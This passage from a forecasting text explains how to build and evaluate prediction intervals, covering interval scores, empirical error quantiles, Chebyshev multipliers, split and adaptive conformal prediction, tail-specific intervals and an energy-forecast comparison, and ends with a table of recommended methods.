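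Brehmer and Gneiting replied by separating the two targets. They support the interval score for equal-tailed intervals, which leave probability α/2 beyond each end. The correct equal-tailed interval always has the lowest expected score, as it does in the table. They also prove that, apart from rescaling, the interval score is essentially the only suitable score that treats both ends alike and does not change when a constant is added to all the data.

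Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no score can work for the shortest interval for many practically relevant kinds of distribution. An example they take from Frongillo and Kash shows why. Suppose one distribution has 95% of its probability spread evenly between 0 and 1, another has 95% spread evenly between 0 and 2, and both have the remaining 5% between 2 and 5. Their shortest 95% intervals are 0 to 1 and 0 to 2, respectively. When the first distribution is true, a working score must give 0 to 1 a better expected score than 0 to 2 by some margin. If a tiny share of the second distribution is mixed in, the interval from 0 to 1 covers slightly less than 95%, so the shortest correct interval jumps to 0 to 2. But expected scores change only slightly, so 0 to 1 still gets the better one, even though it is now wrong. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a score might exist for mixtures of normal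 distributions.

The two papers therefore agree that nobody has a general way to rank shortest intervals, and they disagree about equal-tailed intervals less than it first appears. Askanazi and colleagues object to using the interval score when the researcher doesn't know which quantiles the forecasters meant to report. Someone who commissions forecasts can avoid this problem by asking for the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles in advance. The problem doesn't arise for Gaussian residual intervals, because a normal distribution is symmetric and its shortest interval is also its equal-tailed one. Askanazi and colleagues accept that the interval score works in this case.

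Another practical advantage of equal-tailed intervals is that they stay equal-tailed when, for example, a shop forecasts the logarithm of its sales and converts the limits back to sales. The shortest interval usually does not stay the shortest. Askanazi and colleagues would prefer forecasters to publish whole distributions, which can be ranked with established scores. Brehmer and Gneiting also regard whole distributions as the best form of forecast.

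Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage*, compare models when a regulator has fixed the quantiles. They estimate each model's coverage given the predictors used by all the competing models, and rank the models by how far this coverage typically is from the nominal level. This would expose the climatological forecaster, whose 90% intervals cover only 63% of outcomes when μ is 2. Corradi and colleagues prefer coverage error to average width or a quantile score because it directly measures what the regulator asked for. But the comparison can detect only faults related to the predictors it includes, and estimating coverage across all their values takes more data than counting how many outcomes fall inside the intervals.

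### Comparing widths across series

Average width is a fair comparison only when the methods forecast the same outcomes, and even then it can mislead if the series have different scales. Suppose a retailer sells about 200 units a week of one product and 20,000 of another, and two calibrated methods forecast both. Method A's 95% intervals are 94 units wide for the first product and 4,600 for the second, while Method B's are 47 and 4,704. Method A has the smaller average width, 2,347 units against 2,375.5, even though its interval is twice as wide as Method B's for the first product and only about 2% narrower for the second.

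Method A has the smaller average width, 2,347 against 2,376, but its intervals are twice as wide as Method B's for the first product and only 2% narrower for the second. The second product's widths are so much larger that they make up nearly all of the average. If the retailer recorded that product in boxes of 100, its widths would be 46 under Method A and 47.04 under Method B, and Method B would have the smaller average even though the forecasts were the same.

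The interval score has the same weakness. Multiplying the data and the interval limits by 100 multiplies the score by 100, so an average over many series mostly reflects the series with the largest values. Coverage is a percentage and doesn't change with scale, which may be one reason it is so often reported alone.

A simple fix is to divide each series' widths and scores by a measure of its scale, such as the typical error of a naïve forecast, before averaging. The forecaster should calculate that measure from data before the test period and use the same value for every method. Forecasting competitions, including M4, have used scaled or unscaled versions of the interval score. Another option is to average the logarithms of the widths, so that a 10% reduction counts equally in every series. On this measure Method B is clearly sharper, with a typical width of 470 against 658 for Method A.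 But if forecasters are scored on log width, they can improve their scores almost without limit by giving an interval almost zero width, so logarithms are safer for describing calibrated intervals than for scoring forecasters.

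## Replacing the Gaussian multiplier with quantiles of past errors

A forecaster with enough out-of-sample errors can build intervals without assuming that the errors are normally distributed. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those errors can set the limits of a 95% interval.

### Williams and Goodman's procedure

Williams and Goodman proposed this method in 1971 and tried it on monthly counts of business telephone lines in service. The procedure below follows Chatfield's description of how they collected the errors.

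1. Split the past data into two parts and fit the model to the first part.
2. Forecast the observations in the second part, and store the error at each horizon.
3. Move the earliest observation of the second part into the first, refit the model and forecast again. Continue until the second part is empty.
4. Sort the stored errors separately for each horizon.
5. For a 95% interval, find the error that has 2.5% of the errors below it and the one that has 2.5% above it. Add each of them to the new point forecast.

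The limits don't have to be equally far from the forecast. If the errors are skewed to the right, as they were for the telephone lines, the upper limit is further away. If past forecasts were consistently too low, both limits move up.

Chatfield calls Williams and Goodman's results promising, but few forecasters took up the method. Gardner wrote in 1988 that it was "so tedious that no applications since 1971 appear to have been reported". Chatfield's explanation is that refitting a model at every step was a heavy computation for the computers of the early 1970s. This is hardly an obstacle now, at least for simple models.

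### What 40 errors can support

The number of errors is a more lasting problem. Suppose the shop forecasts 200 for next week and has 40 out-of-sample errors from its one-week forecasts. The five lowest are −31, −24, −21, −19 and −17, and the five highest are +18, +20, +22, +27 and +58.

Since 2.5% of 40 is one, each limit of the 95% interval depends on about one error. If the shop uses the lowest and highest errors, the interval runs from 169 to 258. Without the week with the +58 error, the upper limit would be 227. An 80% interval depends much less on that week. It uses the fourth-lowest and fourth-highest errors and runs from 181 to 220, and dropping the +58 would lower its upper limit only to 218.

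Normal errors have the same problem, but it is less severe. The largest of 40 normal errors varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation nearly half that of the errors. The Gaussian limit, the mean plus 1.96 estimated standard deviations, has a standard deviation only about 0.27 times that of the errors, because all 40 errors contribute to it.

The choice of rank also matters in small samples. Forty sorted errors divide the number line into 41 gaps, including the open-ended one at each end. If the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the next error is equally likely to land in any of these gaps. The range from the lowest error to the highest contains 39 gaps, so its average coverage is 39/41, or 95.1%. Lee and Scholtes use a rule that would pick the second-lowest and the highest of 40 errors, which lowers the average coverage to 92.7%. The difference between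 such rules disappears as the number of errors grows.

### A multiplier that works for any shape

Gardner suggested a shortcut that doesn't require sorting past errors. Chebyshev's inequality states that at most 1/k² of any distribution with a finite variance lies k or more standard deviations from its mean. Setting 1/k² to 5% gives k = 4.47, so Gardner replaced 1.96 with 4.47 and kept the standard deviation of the fitting errors. Across his 111 series, these 95% intervals contained 95.8% of later observations, compared with 79.1% for the Gaussian intervals. His 90% intervals, with a multiplier of 3.16, contained 90.8%.

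This success came from two errors that roughly cancelled. With the correct standard deviation and normal errors, an interval extending 4.47 standard deviations on either side of the forecast would cover more than 99.999% of outcomes. Gardner's standard deviations were too small because they came from fitting errors, and he gives this as the main reason the wide multiplier worked. A forecaster who had already switched to out-of-sample errors would get intervals more than twice as wide as necessary. The method also failed in the series with the least fitting data, those with fewer than 20 fitted observations, where the 95% intervals covered 82.7% of outcomes.

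Gardner's figures show that the pooled errors were not normally distributed. The ratio of true to estimated spread is about 1.5 for his normal intervals but rises to 1.88 and 2.20 for the 90% and 95% Chebyshev intervals. There were more very large errors than a normal distribution would produce, either because individual series had heavy tails or because the standard deviation was underestimated by more in some series than in others.

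### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction also takes its limits from sorted errors, but it chooses the rank so that coverage is at least the nominal level, 1 − α, for any number of errors.

1. Fit the model to one part of the data.
2. Use it to forecast n other observations, called the calibration set, and record the absolute size of each error.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up to a whole number, k. Let q be the k-th smallest absolute error.
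4. Issue the interval from the forecast minus q to the forecast plus q.

The guarantee requires the calibration observations and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but a series with a trend is not.

The proof is a matter of counting. Put the new absolute error together with the n calibration errors and rank all n + 1 of them. Because every order is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 (if there are no ties). The outcome falls inside the interval when the new error is no larger than q, which happens exactly when its rank is k or lower. The probability of this is

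k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties can only raise the coverage.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the errors or the quality of the model. A poor model still gets the right coverage, but its intervals are wide.

For the shop's 40 errors and a 95% level, 41 × 0.95 is 38.95, so k is 39 and q is the second-largest absolute error, 31. The interval runs from 169 to 231. At the 99% level, k would be 41, but there are only 40 errors, so the interval is unbounded. A finite interval needs at least 19 calibration errors at the 95% level and at least 99 at the 99% level.

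### How far coverage can stray

The probability in the proof is an average over the randomness in both the new outcome and the calibration set, but a forecaster has only one calibration set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that if we ran the method twice with different calibration sets and checked each interval on unlimited new data, the two coverage rates would differ.

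These coverage rates follow a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, which *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits to Vovk. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) derives this result by first replacing each calibration error with the share of the error distribution below it. If the errors are independent and their distribution is continuous, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The interval's true coverage is the share below q, which is the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers and therefore has this beta distribution.

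Its mean is k/(n + 1), as in the proof. When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, its variance is

α(1 − α)/(n + 2)

as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows. The table gives the results for 95% intervals, allowing for rounding.

| Calibration errors | Rank used | Average coverage | Standard deviation, in points | Range for the middle 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
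| 50 | 49 | 96.1% | 2.7 | 89.4% to 99.5% |
| 200 | 191 | 95.0% | 1.5 | 91.6% to 97.6% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 95.0% | 0.7 | 93.6% to 96.3% |

With 50 errors, about 28% of calibration sets give true coverage below 95%, and about 3% give less than 90%. The forecaster can't tell from the calibration errors whether theirs is one of these sets.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage. A forecaster can reduce the chance of low coverage by using a higher rank. With 1,000 errors, using rank 960 instead of 951 gives at least 95% coverage for about 92% of calibration sets, and the interval is only about 4% wider if the errors are normal. With 50 errors, the same protection requires using the largest error,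 which raises average coverage to 98%.

Testing the interval on a limited number of outcomes adds binomial noise. If the forecaster calibrates on 50 errors and tests on 100 independent outcomes, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, even when the method works as intended. Kupiec's test uses a standard error of 2.2 points, so it would reject such intervals more often than its nominal 5% rate. A rejection would correctly indicate that a particular interval's coverage is not 95%, but it would not show a fault in the method.

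### Why time series break the guarantee

The order of the data usually matters in a time series. If the shop calibrates its intervals in a calm period and the standard deviation of its errors then doubles, a 95% interval will cover only about 67% of outcomes, assuming normal errors and a large calibration set. Neighbouring errors also tend to be similar, especially when forecasts overlap, so 200 errors may contain far less information than assumed in the table.

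Including turbulent periods in the calibration set improves coverage only on average. In the earlier example with calm and turbulent periods, the resulting 95% interval would still cover only about 90% of outcomes in the turbulent periods. Quantiles account for the shape of the pooled error distribution, but they don't identify which periods need wider intervals.

One remedy combines quantiles with a variance forecast. The forecaster divides each past error by the standard deviation forecast for that date, then replaces 1.96 with the 95% quantile of the absolute standardized errors. If that quantile is 2.3 and the standard deviation forecast for next week is 19.3 units, the interval extends about 44 units on either side of the point forecast. The width then varies from week to week with the variance forecast, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian. This works well only if the variance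 forecasts are good enough to make the standardized errors roughly exchangeable.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès took a different approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method changes the level at which it reads the quantile after every outcome. If α is the miss rate the forecaster wants and αₜ is the rate used for the interval at time t, the update is

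αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095, so a 95% interval becomes a 95.95% one. Each hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so it takes 19 hits to undo one miss.

Over a long record, the miss rate approaches α whatever the data do. To see why, add up the updates over T forecasts and rearrange:

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ₊₁)/(γT)

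Here the last α is the value after the final update. It can't go far below zero, because a negative value makes the interval unbounded, so it always contains the outcome and the next update raises α. It can't go far above 1 either, because the interval is then empty and every miss lowers α. The numerator therefore stays bounded as T grows, and the difference shrinks towards zero.

With a starting value of 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the miss rate over 1,000 forecasts can't exceed 5.6%, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. The lower limit is useless at that length, because a miss rate of zero would also satisfy it.

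The proof uses only the sequence of hits and misses, so *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) can change how the intervals are built and keep the same long-run guarantee. For the same reason, the guarantee does not limit the intervals' width or require the right coverage in any particular month. The shop could forecast zero sales every week and still get the right long-run miss rate by using very wide intervals. Its intervals could also miss 20% of holiday weeks indefinitely, as long as they missed fewer ordinary weeks to compensate.

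Unbounded intervals can appear quickly when the calibration set is small. With 50 errors and the conformal rank rule, the interval becomes unbounded once αₜ falls below 1/51, or 0.0196. If αₜ starts at 0.05 and γ = 0.01, four misses in a row bring it below that threshold.

A small step size γ makes the intervals adapt slowly to a change in spread, while a large one makes their widths jump about. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) addresses this by running several step sizes in parallel and giving more weight to those that have recently worked well. It also gives bounds on coverage over shorter periods. The original method had a similar bound, but only if the forecaster knew how large the shifts were, the data followed a hidden Markov model (one that switches between unobserved states), and the forecasting model stayed fixed. According to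 the later paper, none of these assumptions is reasonable in practice.

### Separate guarantees for the two tails

Split conformal prediction with absolute errors controls the total number of misses but not how many fall on each side of the interval. Suppose the errors follow the shifted exponential distribution from the earlier example, which has no values below −1. With a very large calibration set, the 95% conformal interval extends 2.00 either side of the forecast. Its coverage is right, but every miss falls above it. The Gaussian multiplier of 1.96 gives almost the same interval, so switching to the conformal method does not correct the imbalance here.

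Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, build the two limits separately. They choose miss rates for the lower and upper tails, α⁻ and α⁺, that add up to α. They make one conformal interval with only a lower limit and another with only an upper limit, and keep the range that lies in both. Because any outcome outside this range is beyond one of the limits, the total miss rate is at most α⁻ + α⁺.

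With signed errors, 2.5% in each tail and a large calibration set, this method gives the correct interval for the exponential example. That interval is about 8% narrower than the symmetric one. Cuonzo and Deliu report that the method calibrates each tail better in simulations, especially for skewed and heavy-tailed data. They also apply it to investment returns, where large losses matter more than large gains.

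The miss rates above and below the interval can differ. A shop that loses more from running out than from overstocking might allow 1% of outcomes above and 4% below. A lower miss rate requires more calibration errors, though. For a one-sided limit to be finite, it needs at least 39 errors at a 2.5% miss rate and 99 at 1%. The 95% interval built from absolute errors needs only 19.

The finite-sample guarantee for each tail again depends on exchangeability. For data that are not exchangeable, Cuonzo and Deliu use adaptive updates, whose guarantees hold only in the long run.

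### A comparison on US energy forecasts

*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) compared Gaussian distributions with sorted past errors when records are short. The data came from the US Energy Information Administration's Annual Energy Outlook, which projects prices, production and consumption of different kinds of energy. Kaack and colleagues treated the agency's main scenario as a point forecast for 18 quantities and tested four ways of adding uncertainty to the outlooks published from 2003 to 2014, except 2009.

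They ranked the methods by the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Like the interval score, it rewards both calibration and sharpness, and lower is better. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

| Method | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, spread of past forecast errors | 9 |
| Gaussian, spread of historical changes in the quantity | 3 |
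| Past forecast errors, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
| Past forecast errors, unshifted (Williams and Goodman) | 2 |

The Gaussian methods scored best for 12 of the 18 quantities, but much of the poor performance of Williams and Goodman's method was unrelated to the shape of the errors. Their method assumes that past bias will continue, and the agency's bias did not persist. Correcting the forecasts for past bias improved them for only two quantities, coal production and residential energy consumption, which are also the two for which the unshifted errors scored best. The shifted errors are a fairer test of the normal shape because they don't carry past bias forward.

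Where intervals built from past errors scored best, they scored 1.9% to 12.7% better than the runner-up, always a Gaussian method. A Gaussian method scored best for twelve quantities. For five of these, the runner-up used past errors, and the margin was only 0.9% to 4.7%. For the other seven, the runner-up was the other Gaussian method, so the reported margins don't show how far behind the intervals built from past errors were.

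The shape of the error distribution did seem to matter for coal prices. The agency forecast them too high for many years and then too low, which produced two clusters of errors. The shifted past errors did better on both measures of coal prices and on electricity prices, which follow coal prices closely. These three results are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

The samples were very small. The complete record contained at most 31 errors at any horizon, and fewer were available before the test period. Each quantity had 11 test outlooks at the shortest horizons and only five at the nine-year horizon, and the forecasts overlapped heavily. For three quantities, the best method changed when Kaack and colleagues altered the test period slightly. The study also doesn't show which method gives the best 95% or 99% intervals, because Kaack and colleagues ranked the methods by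 a score that depends on the whole distribution rather than by coverage.

The results support using a Gaussian when there are about 30 errors or fewer, as long as its spread is estimated from out-of-sample errors. Using out-of-sample errors seems to have mattered more than the shape of the distribution. Only 14% of outcomes fell between the agency's highest and lowest scenarios, although the agency does not intend that range to have any particular coverage. The Gaussian based on past errors scored significantly better than the scenarios for all 18 quantities.

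### The case for keeping the Gaussian rule

Chatfield preferred the Gaussian formula because it is simple. He accepted that alternatives may be somewhat better calibrated, but thought them "not necessarily worth the extra effort". But once a forecaster has collected out-of-sample errors, sorting them takes no more effort than calculating their standard deviation. The stronger arguments for the Gaussian formula are that it needs fewer errors and can provide limits beyond the range of the observed errors.

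The value of these advantages depends on the nominal level. The second column of the table shows how many times as many errors quantiles need as the Gaussian rule to estimate each limit equally precisely, assuming normal errors and large samples. The other columns assume heavy-tailed errors from a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The last column shows how many independent calibration errors a conformal interval needs before its typical coverage error is no larger than the Gaussian interval's.

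| Nominal level | Errors needed relative to Gaussian, normal errors | Gaussian coverage, heavy-tailed errors | Errors needed to match Gaussian coverage, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times | 67.3% | 7 |
| 80% | 1.6 times | 88.7% | 20 |
| 95% | 2.4 times | 95.7% | about 880 |
| 99% | 5.5 times | 97.9% | 99 |

The last column slightly favours the Gaussian rule because it assumes that the forecaster knows the standard deviation exactly. Even so, quantiles do better at the 80% level with only 20 errors. At the 95% level they need hundreds of errors to do better, because the Gaussian interval happens to have nearly the right coverage there. Chatfield's advice to quote 80% or 90% intervals to avoid problems in the tails weakens his case for the normal multiplier, because at those levels quantiles are fairly stable and the normal multiplier can be quite inaccurate.

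The comparison at the 95% level depends on the errors being symmetric. If they are skewed, the Gaussian multiplier can put a limit in the wrong place, so a user who cares about only one limit may prefer the quantile of past errors, even though it is noisier.

When errors are normal, quantiles lose little coverage at moderate levels. In Lee and Scholtes's simulations, one-step 80% intervals built from quantiles covered about 78% of outcomes, compared with 79% to 80% for Gaussian intervals built from the same out-of-sample errors. In the study of weekly deaths, raw quantiles did worse than a smooth skewed distribution fitted to past errors, so a fitted distribution can be a useful compromise when errors are not normal and there are few of them.

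At the 99% level, a forecaster with 40 errors can't get a finite conformal interval. The Gaussian rule gives one at 2.58 standard deviations, but 40 errors are too few to confirm that this is wide enough, and the 99% Gaussian limits for Hendricks's currency portfolios covered less than 99% of outcomes. A rescaled t-distribution is a more cautious way to extrapolate from a short record, though it still relies on an assumption about errors the forecaster has never seen.

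Long horizons favour the Gaussian rule more clearly. Lee and Scholtes, for example, have 81 errors at ten steps ahead, but only nine come from forecasts that don't overlap. The largest few errors will often come from the same shock, so a 95% quantile may depend on a single event. Overlap makes the standard deviation less reliable too, but all 81 errors contribute to it. Errors many steps ahead are also often closer to normal, unless one rare event, such as a policy change, can dominate the total error.

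These considerations lead to the following choices. The thresholds are approximate and refer to independent out-of-sample errors, so overlapping forecasts need more.

| Conditions | Suitable choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 errors | Gaussian rule, with the t correction for a short record |
| 20 or more errors, 50% or 80% interval | Quantiles |
| 40 to several hundred errors, 95% interval, symmetric errors | Gaussian rule |
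| 40 to several hundred errors, 95% interval, skewed errors | A separate quantile for each tail, or a fitted skewed distribution |
| About 1,000 errors or more, 95% or 99% interval | Quantiles |
| 99% interval with fewer than about 200 errors | Rescaled t-distribution |
| Long horizon with few non-overlapping errors | Gaussian rule, with the spread of errors at that horizon |
| Spread that changes in a predictable way | Variance forecast multiplied by a quantile of standardized errors |
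| Spread that changes in ways the forecaster can't model | Adaptive conformal inference, with a check on interval width |
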